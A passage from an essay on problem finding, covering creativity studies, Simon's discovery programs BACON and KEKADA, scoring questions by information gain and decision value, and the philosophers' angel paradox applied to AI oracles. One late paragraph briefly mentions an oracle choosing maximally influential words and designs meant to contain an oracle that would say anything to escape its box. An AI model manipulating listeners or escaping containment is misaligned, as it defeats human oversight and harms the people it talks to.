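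Students' scores on set tasks and on tasks they chose themselves correlated only .32, so those who produced many ideas for a set task were often not the ones who did best with a task of their own. The scores on self-chosen tasks also helped to predict how many creative activities the students reported, such as painting pictures or setting up experiments. They accounted for an extra 9% of the variation after Runco and Okuda had allowed for the scores on set tasks.

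Wakefield's similar study of 23 fifth-graders had found a correlation of .75. The children suggested what various figures could be, but one card was blank and they had to draw the figure first. Runco and Okuda suggested that finding and solving become separate skills during adolescence. They may be right, but both samples were tiny and the two studies used different tests.

Kovar found an even sharper separation among 80 painters and printmakers in Chicago, all seven to twelve years out of art school. Half had received at least one review in a respected art publication. Each artist had ten minutes to ask as many questions as possible about a collection of objects that included candles, thumb tacks, a C-clamp and a piece of card with a hole in it. A question scored low if it was about what something was, and high if it transformed the objects or drew out an implication. The artists also solved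 puzzles by rearranging matchsticks.

The reviewed artists outscored the others by more than one standard deviation on the questions and by about half of one on the other task. Within each group, scores on the two tasks were not reliably correlated, with correlations of .05 to .07 among the reviewed artists and −.16 to −.21 among the others, depending on who scored the questions.

Such correlations might be too low for two ordinary reasons. Scores that vary a lot from one occasion to the next can't correlate strongly with anything, and Runco and Okuda's scores for self-chosen tasks were only moderately consistent from test to test. Matchstick puzzles are also an odd measure of how well a painter solves problems. A test of problem solving within painting, such as getting a difficult composition to work, might have correlated more strongly with the quality of the artists' questions. Even so,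 if problem finding and problem solving were the same ability, they should have been more closely related in both teenagers and artists.

Runco and Okuda point out that their tests only required students to define a problem, which is different from recognising that one exists.

### Losing the skill

If the two skills are separate, people could leave the solving to an AI system and keep finding the problems themselves. In their 2026 essay, Ting and colleagues warn that this arrangement might speed up problem solving in astronomy, but that scientists might also lose the expertise they need to find problems. They also worry that astronomers who delegate too much observation may become worse at designing new ways to observe and at judging other people's designs.

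The argument is plausible because people learn what is normal by doing routine work. An astronomer who has cleaned up thousands of images knows what a detector fault looks like, so she can tell when a smudge is something else. The town's doctor can recognise an unusual spring because she has treated children through many ordinary ones. If an oracle had handled those ordinary cases, she might not know that thirty tired children was a large number.

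Ting and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but don't test it. Older psychology research bears on it a little. Arlin proposed that problem finding is a stage of mental development that comes after the ability to solve problems by abstract reasoning, and that people need this ability to reach the later stage but don't always get there. In her data, everyone who scored high on problem finding had reached the earlier stage. But Kovar reports that when Cropper and colleagues tried to repeat the study in 1977, 14% of the people who had not reached the earlier stage scored high on problem finding. Even if Arlin was right, people don't always have to keep practising a skill after they have used it to learn something else.

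The textbook extract on HKU's page describes later work in which Moore found that experienced teachers asked higher-level questions than student teachers and explored their surroundings more fully before acting. This fits the idea that problem finding develops through years of solving problems, but experienced teachers have also had more practice at other things, including finding problems.

Kovar's near-zero correlations between artists' skill at puzzles and the quality of their questions don't settle whether giving up routine solving harms problem finding, because all 80 artists had spent years working in their own field and none had stopped. To test this, researchers would have to follow two similar groups of scientists, only one of which had handed its routine solving to AI, and compare the problems they found several years later. If the group using AI found worse problems, then a very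 good oracle could gradually worsen the questions people ask it.

None of these experiments tested a machine, and their scoring would not transfer easily to one. Counting questions about a candle and a box of tacks is a rough way to compare people, because the count sometimes correlates with their other creative work. A language model can write hundreds of such questions in a minute, and correlations found in people don't show what that count would mean. Csikszentmihalyi later used the distinction between finding and solving problems to criticise Simon's computer programs for scientific discovery. But that argument depends on what the programmers had already given the programs, which no test of art students could settle.

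## Noticing that there is a problem

Csikszentmihalyi's criticism centred on BACON, a program that Simon developed with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow between 1978 and 1990. BACON takes columns of numbers and looks for a formula that connects them. Its best-known result is a law that the astronomer Johannes Kepler published in 1619: the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Simon thought the program helped explain how people make discoveries like Kepler's, but Csikszentmihalyi thought it left out the most important part, finding the problem.

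### How BACON finds Kepler's law

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, explain that BACON relates two quantities using three simple rules. If the quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a quantity stays constant, BACON reports that as a law. Each new ratio or product becomes another column, and the program applies the same rules to it.

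The table shows the steps for four planets, using modern figures from a teaching exercise by Wolfram (2019), *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law*. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

| Planet | Distance *D* | Period *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
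| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

From Mercury to Mars, distance from the sun (*D*) and orbital period (*P*) rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*². This value is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

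The first version of BACON had an easier task. Heeffer writes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that its developers used three made-up planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and admitted that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly. A later version, BACON.3, used realistic figures for six planets. It worked with the number of degrees each planet moves round the Sun in a day (about 4.1 for Mercury and 0.03 for Saturn) instead of the planet's period.

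Even with realistic figures, people had done a lot of the work before the program started:

- They had chosen the quantities. Somebody thought that a planet's distance might be related to its period, and left out its colour and its moons.
- They had turned observations into usable numbers. An astronomer can't see how far a planet is from the Sun, and has to work it out from a theory of how the planets are arranged.
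- They had written the rules for forming ratios and products, decided what would count as a law, and set how much error the program should ignore.
- They had decided that these numbers were worth examining at all.

According to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, BACON.3 could discover and ignore irrelevant variables, so it might have coped with an extra column listing each planet's brightness. But it could not have supplied the distances if the programmers had left them out.

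Heeffer found more help of this kind in another of BACON's successes, the law of refraction, which uses the sines of two angles to describe how light bends when it passes from air into water. BACON.4 had no rule for trying sines, so its developers told it to examine them. BACON.5 received the side lengths of a right-angled triangle instead, but dividing one length by another gives the sine.

The data available before the law's discovery would also have misled the program. For centuries the standard source was a table by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, in which rays that enter water at 10, 20 and 30 degrees bend to 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees, and each further step adds half a degree less than the one before. Heeffer found that a simple quadratic formula fits this table perfectly, so an early version of BACON.5 that could fit such curves should have found the wrong law.

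Kepler had a nearly identical table by the medieval scholar Witelo. He noticed the same half-degree pattern and concluded that Witelo had touched up his measurements. BACON's rules treat a perfect pattern as a success, but Kepler took it as a sign that something was wrong with the table, partly because his own calculations disagreed with Witelo's. Kepler's theory was wrong too, since he never found the law of sines, but it gave him a reason to be suspicious.

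### The exchange of 1988

Simon and Csikszentmihalyi argued about these programs in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Simon held that discovery, including the discovery of new problems, is ordinary problem solving. For example, the biochemist Hans Krebs had a new academic post and needed a research programme, so in Simon's description the problem he had to solve was designing one. Csikszentmihalyi replied that, on this account, any academic coming up for tenure ought to produce a creative problem. He added that many brilliant students start graduate school after seventeen years of practice at solving problems, but few of them can find an important new one for a thesis.

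Csikszentmihalyi objected that BACON's programmers had selected its data because they already knew the data contained a regularity, and that they had also given the program its ability to describe regularities. He wrote that a reasonably bright high school student with the same information would eventually find the same laws, and that nobody would call the student creative for it.

He then said that a creative machine would have to choose among vague concerns and turn some of them into problems it could solve. It would also have to be able to refuse a problem, and even to "pull its plug if it feels like it". Refusing mattered to him because he did not think it reasonable to work on a problem just because somebody had presented it. Building a bomb that could destroy the planet would be unreasonable, however rational each step was.

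The ability to refuse problems is not a good test by itself, because a program that rejected every third problem would pass. Csikszentmihalyi presumably wanted a machine that would refuse for good reasons. Such a machine would need some way to judge which problems are worth solving, whether or not it would also need to care.

Csikszentmihalyi and Simon disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Csikszentmihalyi wrote that he had never meant that creativity was only problem finding, and that programs might one day do what creative people do. The BACON team guessed that finding laws in data takes only 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. Simon had written in 1962, with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, that "perhaps the real creativity lies in the problem selection". Liu (1996) quotes this remark and the example that followed it, a program called Logic Theorist. When the program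 worked backwards from a theorem it was trying to prove, it proposed other theorems that would help and tried to prove those first. Liu objects that such programs find only subproblems of a problem that somebody has given them.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether finding a subproblem is the same kind of process as finding a problem in the first place. If it is, a machine that finds enough subproblems could eventually find a problem without being given one to start from.

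### People with Kepler's numbers

A year after Csikszentmihalyi's remark about the high school student, an experiment came close to testing it. Qin and Simon (1989), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers measured or where they came from. They asked them to find a law that summarised the data, and recorded the participants as they worked. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. The participants mostly tried out different mathematical functions, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

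Simon could claim that finding the law in the numbers does not require Kepler's talent, because some ordinary people did it in a laboratory. Their methods were similar enough to BACON's that the program looks like a fair model of this part of the work. The result also counts a little against Csikszentmihalyi, who made it sound as if any bright person would eventually find the law. Most of the participants did not, although they might have with more time.

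But Csikszentmihalyi could accept all of this, because the participants knew they were looking for a law and had only the two relevant columns to look at. Qin and Simon removed the labels so that nobody could remember the answer, but this also kept the participants from wondering why planets farther from the Sun should take longer to go round it. A test of noticing would have to hide the two columns in a thick almanac, give people the almanac for some other purpose, and see whether anyone asked about the columns.

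### Surprise as a source of problems

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) proposed a way for problems to arise without anyone assigning them. He imagined someone picking wildflowers on a mountain who is distracted by something shining in the rocks and finds gold. Simon concluded that one way to find a problem is to try to solve a different one. He admitted that this doesn't explain where the original problem came from.

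The distraction can lead to a problem only if it surprises the finder, which requires that she expected something else. Simon's main example was his first piece of research. As a student in Chicago in 1935, he studied how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. One part of the organisation maintained them and another ran the activities, and they often argued over how to divide the budget. Simon had studied economics, which suggested that the last dollar spent on maintenance should do as much good as the last dollar spent on the activity leaders' pay.

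He saw no sign that anybody was using this rule, and he couldn't see how anyone could, because nobody knew how to compare a better-kept playground with a better-run one. His new problem was how people decide when they can't make the calculation that economic theory assumes. His first answer was that people simplify the decision by adopting the goals of their own department. The broader problem led to his work on bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited ability to calculate often look for an option that is good enough. He wrote that the problem had lasted him fifty-two years and that he had never needed another.

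A new problem arises when an observation contradicts an expectation created by a theory. Simon noted that he would have found the behaviour of Milwaukee's officials entirely natural if he had not been trained in economics. Likewise, thirty tired children would surprise the town's doctor only if she expected fewer.

Whether a fact is surprising therefore depends on the observer. When Simon started learning Chinese, it struck him that an educated reader knows about 7,000 characters but the language has only about 1,200 distinct syllables, so on average six characters share each sound. He noticed this because he was new to the language, whereas his Chinese colleagues had always known it and found nothing odd in it. Together they used it to test whether people store words in short-term memory as sounds. People could normally remember six or seven unrelated characters, but only about two when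 the characters all sounded the same.

Having the right knowledge is not always enough to notice a problem. Around 1965, Simon and Jeffery Paige gave high school students algebra problems that made no physical sense, such as ones whose solution was a board of negative length. They asked the students only to write the equations. Some students translated the words literally. Others misread the problem in a way that happened to make it possible. A third group asked whether there was a contradiction. All of them presumably knew that a board can't have a negative length, but only the third group checked the problem against that knowledge. These students also drew diagrams in which the contradiction was visible. Similarly, an oracle might know everything about stomach pain and still answer a parent's question without comparing the case with any others in its records.

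### A program that reacts to surprises

Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built the mechanism into a program called KEKADA, which they modelled largely on how Krebs worked. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes how the program sets an expected range for the result before each experiment. For instance, it might predict that liver tissue with two added chemicals will produce urea at a rate of 2 to 10 units. If the rate is 20, the program records a surprise and starts to investigate it.

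The program does this with a small set of strategies. It tries to make the effect larger, checks whether similar substances also produce it, and leaves out ingredients to see which ones matter. It only proposes the experiments, and the user supplies the results.

In one run, Kulkarni and Simon started KEKADA with a surprise that Krebs had faced in 1933: kidney tissue produced ammonia from a substance called ornithine. The program tested related substances and found that amino acids in general had this effect. It predicted that glutamic acid, another amino acid, would behave like the rest, but glutamic acid produced less of one product than predicted, so the program switched to investigating the shortfall. It hypothesized that a side reaction was using up the product, and proposed adding a chemical to block the reaction. The product then increased, which the program had allowed for, but so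 did the ammonia, which it had not predicted. This second surprise led it to test whether ammonia was reacting with something, and it found that ammonia and glutamic acid combine to form glutamine. This was one of Krebs's important discoveries.

The run is the best evidence for Simon's side of the argument. Kulkarni and Simon supplied the starting surprise, but the program detected the other two itself, and nobody had told it to study glutamic acid in particular. It based some of its expectations on its own earlier experiments with other amino acids. By Liu's standard these were still subproblems, since they all arose within a study of ornithine. But a scientist who started with a question about ornithine and discovered the glutamine reaction would probably get credit for finding a problem.

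Kulkarni and Simon took the program's strategies from records of how scientists had worked, so it is less impressive that the program retraced a scientist's steps. However, it also rediscovered the structure of ordinary alcohol and the fact that a changing current in one coil can produce a current in another, and 28 of its 43 rules were not specific to any field.

The other reason is that KEKADA abandons all its earlier goals to pursue each new surprise it detects. Kulkarni and Simon found that this worked well on the problems they tried, where one oddity often led to a better one. In the town it would be dangerous, because a program investigating the sick children would drop that investigation as soon as the library reported an unusual number of overdue books. Kulkarni and Simon concluded that the program, as it stood, would not make a good experimental scientist, because it lacked many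 of the methods real scientists use.

### Questions that arise from gaps

Some questions arise with no surprise at all, because what people know simply leaves something open. The Polish logician Andrzej Wiśniewski gave an exact definition of this, which he called question evocation. It relies on the idea of a direct answer, meaning a statement that gives exactly as much information as the question asks for. A set of statements *X* evokes a question *Q* if

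1. whenever all the statements in *X* are true, at least one direct answer to *Q* is true; and
2. *X* does not entail any particular direct answer to *Q*.

Suppose the town's doctor has established two things:

- The well water, mould in the school or an infection is making the children ill.
- It is not an infection.

Together, these statements evoke the question "Is it the water or the mould?" At least one of the two answers has to be true, but the statements don't establish which. They would not evoke this question without the second statement, because both answers could then be false, for example if the cause were an infection. If the doctor also learned that the school had no mould, the statements would entail that the water was to blame and would no longer evoke the question.

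A computer can check these conditions in simple cases like this one, but a program that tried to notice problems by listing every question the town's knowledge evokes would never finish. That knowledge evokes the question "Is *A* true?" for every statement *A* that it neither proves nor disproves. The question has two direct answers, *A* and not-*A*. One of them must be true, so the first condition holds. The second holds because the town's knowledge settles neither. The list would include whether it will rain on the town hall tomorrow, the day after, and every day after that.

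Even a short list of possible causes produces far too many questions. Suppose the town doesn't know whether an infection, the water, mould or the new nurse's record-keeping is involved. Each of these four may or may not be, which makes 16 combinations. Every way of splitting the 16 into two groups corresponds to a yes-or-no question about which group contains the truth, and there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 ways to do it. "Is the water involved?" is one of these questions, but nearly all the others are pointless mixtures that no doctor would ask.

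Evocation also leaves out the kind of problem that interested Simon. If the doctor believes that no more than 15 children ever fall ill in a spring, and then counts 30, her beliefs contradict each other. In standard logic, contradictory statements entail everything, including every answer to every question, so the second condition fails and her beliefs evoke no question. She first has to revise a belief, for instance by limiting the maximum of 15 to ordinary springs. Then she can ask what is different about this spring. She can use her surprise to choose where to look among the endless open questions, but the logical definition gives her no way to choose.

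### What surprise leaves open

Looking for surprises works much better as a filter than searching for gaps, but it still flags too many things. Suppose a program tracks a thousand monthly figures for the town, such as school absences, library loans and sales of cough syrup, and sets each expected range so that 99 percent of ordinary months fall inside it. In an ordinary month, it will report about ten surprises. Wider ranges would reduce false alarms, but they might also cause the program to miss the sick children.

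The size of a surprise is not a reliable guide to its importance. Sales of sun cream might rise tenfold in the first hot week of the year, while the number of children with stomach pains only doubles. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) warn in *Discovery Foundation Models* that an apparent anomaly may also be an artefact of measurement. A new nurse who writes down more complaints, for example, would produce such an anomaly. Somebody still has to rank the surprises by interest or importance. Csikszentmihalyi was right that Simon's programs did not do this, and he said it was one of the things they would need before they began to approach creativity.

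Simon's own career shows that someone can be surprised by a problem and keep it in mind for years without knowing when to work on it. Possibly as early as 1936, he came across figures with an astonishing pattern. The second most common word in a book appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. The populations of American cities follow a similar rule. He didn't find an explanation until 1954, and he wrote that in the meantime the pattern was like an itch he needed to scratch now and then.

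The same example supports Csikszentmihalyi's complaint about selected data. Simon could be surprised by the pattern only because other people had already counted the words. He conceded the general point, comparing the search for a law to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins with catching the rabbit.

Yet Csikszentmihalyi's standard is too strict if it requires a problem finder to start from nothing. Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds because they were relevant to his professor's research project, and his expectations came from economics courses. He still found a problem that neither the professor nor the courses had given him. If Simon counts as a problem finder despite inheriting his starting point and expectations, a machine shouldn't be automatically disqualified for inheriting its own.

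The range of subjects that the expectations cover matters more. KEKADA's were mostly about chemistry, so it could not have detected anything unusual in a budget. A modern language model has learned expectations about far more subjects than Kulkarni and Simon could have typed in, and it may well be able to estimate roughly how often children get stomach pains. But it would need local records to determine what is normal in this particular town. If the school secretary had always recorded absences without a reason, there would be no figures from earlier springs to compare with this one, and somebody would have to start counting cases to establish a baseline.

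## Choosing which question is worth asking

After counting its sick children, the town still has more questions than it can follow up. It could test the wells, look for mould in the school, or find out why library loans have doubled. The two standard ways to score such questions are by how much an answer would reduce somebody's uncertainty and by how much it would improve a decision. These methods often rank questions differently, and both have a few prerequisites that must be met before anyone can calculate a score.

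### Two ways to score a question

Suppose that *H* is a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The usual measure of uncertainty about them is their entropy, in bits:

Ent(*H*) = −Σ *P*(*h*) log₂ *P*(*h*),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses *h*. It is 0 for somebody who is certain and 1 for somebody waiting to see how a fair coin landed. The expected information gain of a question *Q* is the average drop in entropy from learning its answer:

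EIG(*Q*) = Ent(*H*) − Σ *P*(*a*) Ent(*H* | *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*, and Ent(*H* | *a*) is the uncertainty that remains after each one.

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning the answer before deciding. If EU(*d*) is the expected payoff of option *d*, then

VOI(*Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) max EU(*d* | *a*) − max EU(*d*),

where each maximum is over the available options. Neither idea is new: *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which describes an AI system that designs its own experiments, credits information gain to Lindley in 1956 and the value of information to Howard in 1966.

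Suppose the town has narrowed the cause to the well (probability 0.6) or mould in the school (probability 0.4), and can afford one remedy. Option A is to replace the well. Option B is to move lessons to the town hall and hand out bottled water there, which gets the children away from the mould and reduces how much well water they drink. The payoff is how many of every ten ill children would recover by autumn.

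| Option | If it is the well (0.6) | If it is mould (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: replace the well | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B: move the lessons | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

Without more information, the town should choose A and expect 6 recoveries for every ten sick children. If an oracle named the cause first, the town would choose A for the well and B for mould, and would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 recoveries. So the oracle's answer is worth 3.2 recoveries for every ten sick children.

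All of that gain comes from the answer "mould", which leads the town to switch from A to B and get 8 recoveries instead of none. That answer has a probability of 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 recoveries. If the oracle answers "the well", the town does what it would have done anyway. *Comparing Questions and Answers* (van Rooij, 2009) defines the value of a question this way, as the average value of its answers, where an answer has value only if it changes what somebody does.

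Now suppose the mayor has tossed a fair coin and covered it with her hand. Asking how it landed would yield 1 bit, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from asking about the cause of the illness. But the town would do the same thing either way, so the answer is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general condition for AI assistants: a question has no positive information value if its answer would not change the assistant's beliefs, what it is permitted to do, or the value of its later actions.

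Information gain can give a high score to a question that doesn't help the decision, even when *H* contains only the well and the mould. Asking about the coin then scores zero, so a defender of information gain could call the comparison with the coin unfair. But suppose a grant lets the town replace the well and clean the school together, so that option A now leads to 10 recoveries whichever is the cause. The cause is as uncertain as before, and asking about it still yields 0.97 bits. Yet the question is now worthless for this decision, because the town will choose A whatever it hears and expects 10 recoveries with or without the answer. The answer might still help a neighbouring town with a similar well, but that benefit adds to the question's value only if somebody counts that town's children in the payoffs.

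Conversely, a question can be worth asking even if its answer yields zero bits about which option is right. In an example of van Rooij's, John is secretly in love with Mary and has to decide whether to go to a party. He thinks she is as likely to come as not, and as likely to welcome his advances as to rebuff them. If he goes, he gets 12 if she comes and welcomes him, 2 if she comes and rebuffs him, and 0 if she isn't there. If he stays at home, he gets 8 if she also stays away and 0 if she goes. The right choice therefore depends only on whether Mary will be there, and learning how she would respond to him yields no information about that. But if he learned that she would welcome him, going would be worth 6 on average and staying at home only 4, so he would change his mind and go.

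A question about a rare danger can also score low on information but high on its value to a decision. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), an essay on what happens to science once AI can generate millions of plausible hypotheses, argues that a rare event with serious consequences may deserve attention even if studying it would yield little information. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a gas main under a school is leaking. Finding out would yield only 0.08 bits. But suppose emptying the school has a value of 1,000 if there is a leak and −20 if there isn't. If the town didn't ask, it would leave the children where they are, so asking is worth 10 on average.

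### Where the payoffs come from

Information gain has payoffs built in, even though it seems to rank questions without them. *Model Discovery Agent* derives this for a case where the only decision is to state a probability for each hypothesis, and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the true hypothesis. The best policy is to state one's honest probabilities, and the expected payoff is then minus the entropy. Learning an answer raises the expected payoff by exactly the information gain. In the town's original problem, the expected payoff rises from −0.97 to 0.

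Information gain is therefore the value of information for somebody who wants to know which hypothesis is true and doesn't mind which one it is. That describes a good scientist fairly well. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, note that psychologists' models of how people ask questions deliberately ignore which hypothesis a researcher would like to be true. The description fits a public health doctor less well, because she has reason to think overlooking lead is worse than overlooking a little mould.

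Another way to avoid choosing payoffs would be to find a question that is best whatever the payoffs are, and sometimes one exists. Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely causes is responsible for the illness: infection, water, mould or the new nurse's record-keeping. The town has two separate decisions to make. Replacing the well is worth 6 if the water is to blame and −4 if it isn't. Calling in the regional laboratory is worth 4 if the cause is one it can detect (infection or water) and −4 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0 for either decision.

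| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value for deciding about the well | Value for deciding about the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four is it? | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Is it either an infection or the water? | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Is it the water? | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1 |

"Which of the four is it?" is at least as good as the two yes-or-no questions for any decision, because anyone who knows its answer also knows theirs. Neither yes-or-no question settles the other, and which one is better depends on the decision. Van Rooij reports a theorem that one question is worth at least as much as another in every possible decision problem if and only if each of its answers implies an answer to the other. When neither question is finer than the other in this sense, some payoffs favour the first and others favour the second.

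The theorem is a special case of a result by the statistician David Blackwell. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends it for fields such as drug discovery, where an experimenter's aims may be partly unknown or may change. That is good advice when one experiment includes the other, but it doesn't help a town choose between testing the well and inspecting the school, since neither result would reveal the other.

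In most real choices, somebody has to decide what matters and how much. King (2026), who has spent over twenty years building robot scientists, lists in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* things that AI already does better than human scientists, such as searching huge sets of hypotheses. But King thinks people are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". That is King's judgement, though other researchers have since begun to measure how well AI systems judge research proposals.

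### Where the possibilities come from

Both scores also need a list of things that might be true. Coenen and colleagues describe such a model as having four parts: a set of hypotheses, a set of questions to choose from, a prediction of how likely each answer is, and a measure of how good each answer would be. They illustrate this with someone who finds a friend's cat in a bag. The bag might smell of food, a noise might have frightened the cat, or the friend might be short of money and plan to sell it. "Was there food in the bag?" turns out to be a good question, because the friend once spilled yoghurt there. But if the person had never thought of food, no formula would have made up for the missing hypothesis. Coenen and colleagues concede that people don't always start an inquiry with explicit hypotheses, and that the value of a question can't always be computed.

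The probabilities matter as well as the list. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and say which they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Logically they should turn over the A and the 7, since only those could break the rule. Most people pick the A, many pick the 2, and few pick the 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that the 2 yields more expected information than the 7 if vowels and even numbers are rare. So whether people chose well depends on how common they thought vowels were, which the four cards don't show.

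AI systems for choosing experiments take over some of this work. *ProbeAudit* (2026) describes a method that picks the experiment most likely to separate rival explanations, but someone must first supply the explanations and the experiments. In *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model proposes the candidate explanations, and conventional software calculates how probable each one is and which experiment would best tell them apart. If even the best candidate fits the data badly, the language model proposes more. This resembles how KEKADA, Simon and Kulkarni's program, reacted to surprises, except that with *Model Discovery Agent* nobody has to write the new hypotheses in advance.

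The weakness is that the system divides all of its probability among the candidates it already has and reserves none for explanations that nobody has proposed. If the town's list were infection, mould and the new nurse, the three probabilities would add up to 1, and testing the well would score zero for both information and value. It would keep doing so until one of the three explanations failed badly enough to set off a search for others. A language model trained on the medical literature would probably put water on the list from the start, so it seems that machines can now supply many of the possibilities, though it is less clear where they would get the payoffs.

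### The angel's offer

An obvious shortcut is to ask the oracle what to ask it. Philosophers have debated this idea for almost thirty years through a thought experiment that has an angel in place of a computer.

In *The Paradox of the Question*, Markosian (1997) tells of an angel who appears at a large philosophy conference and offers to answer one question truthfully. The philosophers ask for a day to think. Somebody wants to know whether to check a car's oil when the engine is hot or cold, but the others would rather learn something important. They consider asking what the best question is and what its answer is, but that would be two questions. They consider asking only for the answer to the best question, but the angel might say "seven", and they wouldn't know what it meant. A young logician then suggests asking for a pair made up of the best question they could ask and its answer. The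 angel replies that the pair is the question they have just asked and the answer they are now hearing, then disappears. Markosian ends by asking what went wrong.

The story can be turned into a paradox in which the logician's question seems to be the best one if and only if it isn't. Suppose it is the best question. Then the correct answer is a pair made up of that question and the answer itself, which is useless, so the question can't have been the best. Suppose instead that the best question is a different one, such as how to end world hunger. Then the correct answer to the logician's question would contain both the question about hunger and its answer, so the philosophers would learn everything they could have learned by asking about hunger, and also that it was the best thing to ask. That makes the logician's question at least as good as the supposedly best one, and apparently better.

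Sider (1997), in *On the Paradox of the Question*, replies that the angel must be an impostor, because the answer was false. A pair that nobody can use is not the answer to the best question. One can also easily avoid the paradox by denying that any single question is better than all the others, since several could be tied.

But Sider found a version of the paradox that allows for ties. The philosophers now ask for a pair consisting of one of the best questions and one of its answers. If this request is itself among the best questions, the angel could answer it with the same useless kind of pair. A plain question about hunger doesn't carry that risk, so it is slightly better than the request, which therefore isn't among the best. But then the angel has to name a plain question and answer it, which removes the risk and makes the request as good as that question, so it is among the best after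 all. Sider didn't know how to resolve this.

Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011) offer two solutions in *The Paradox of the Question*. One is to deny that there are any best questions, because for every question there might be a better one. Sider had considered this and found it hard to believe that pure logic could prove that there are no best questions. Sider had also pointed out that if the angel allows only fifteen seconds for the question, only finitely many questions could be asked in English. In any finite list of questions, at least one is not beaten by any other, so this solution seems unavailable when there is a time limit.

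The other solution works with or without a time limit. Wasserman and Whitcomb point out that plain questions are risky too. If someone asked an unhelpful angel "What is the solution to world hunger?", it could truthfully answer "The solution to world hunger." If every question risks a useless answer, the request for a pair is no worse than the rest, and there is no longer any reason to exclude it from the best questions.

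### Better questions for the angel

Sider advised the philosophers to ask for a true proposition "that would be most beneficial for us to be told" instead of asking about questions. This request doesn't mention questions, so it can't refer to itself, and "seven" could not be the reply because nobody benefits from hearing it.

According to Wasserman and Whitcomb, Alexander and Michael Scott thought in 1999 that this was too modest. They would have asked for the answers to every possible question in one long sequence, with the word "rhubarb" wherever a question has no answer. But the useful answers might come after an endless run of silly ones.

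Varzi (2001), in *The Best Question*, solves this by having the angel sort the list. To keep the list finite, Varzi asks only for truths that fit into a fixed number of words from a fixed vocabulary. The angel puts one truth before another if people would benefit more from hearing it first. If two truths can't be compared, the shorter one goes first, with alphabetical order breaking ties in length. The order matters because people might need to learn some fact within a year to avoid accidentally blowing up the planet. If a diet of pasta puttanesca and kumquats made people live longer, the angel would mention it early, and they would live to hear more of the list.

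Varzi also removes truths that are logically equivalent to earlier ones and pairs each truth with the question it answers, so that people can look up a particular topic, such as checking the oil. The final version of the question is what the list would sound like if Varzi read it aloud, which guards against an angel who speaks more and more slowly and never finishes the first item.

Even then, the angel has to be willing to help. Wasserman and Whitcomb note that an honest but unfriendly angel could privately name the whole list "Bill" and answer "Bill". Their remedy is to word the question so that an unhelpful answer would be a lie. Roughly, they ask the angel to name something such that telling them about it would give them "a maximally beneficial experience". Suppose the angel names some suitable thing "Darrel" and answers "Darrel". It has now told them about Darrel without giving them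 such an experience, so it is false that telling them about Darrel would give them one, and an honest angel can't give that answer.

The question still has a gap if there is no greatest possible benefit because the angel could always say something better. In that case, the honest reply is that no such thing exists. Wasserman and Whitcomb therefore add two fallback clauses. The first asks for an experience that is more than "very very … very beneficial", with an enormous number of "very"s, and the second asks, failing that, for the most beneficial one the angel can manage. A larger number of "very"s would always make the question slightly better, so they conclude that there may be no best question to ask, though they would still ask theirs.

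This last question would be an odd one to ask an AI oracle. To answer it, the oracle would have to choose whatever words would have the greatest effect on the listener, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their rules to prevent. The answer would also be hard to check, and its effects might be hard to reverse. The philosophers can take that risk because they stipulated that the angel is honest, whereas the designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* are meant for an oracle that would say anything to escape its box.

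### Beneficial for whom?

The self-reference is a fairly minor obstacle. Sider's question about propositions and Varzi's proposed list both avoid it. The problem also depends on the angel's one-question limit, which most oracles don't have. The town could ask in the morning what it ought to ask, then ask that question in the afternoon, without having to combine the two in an ordered pair.

The word "beneficial" is harder to get rid of. It appears in Sider's question, in Varzi's ordering and in every version of Wasserman and Whitcomb's question, and the angel's answer depends almost entirely on what it means. Varzi spells out the tie-breaking rule, down to the alphabetical order, but relies on the angel to know which truths would do people more good.

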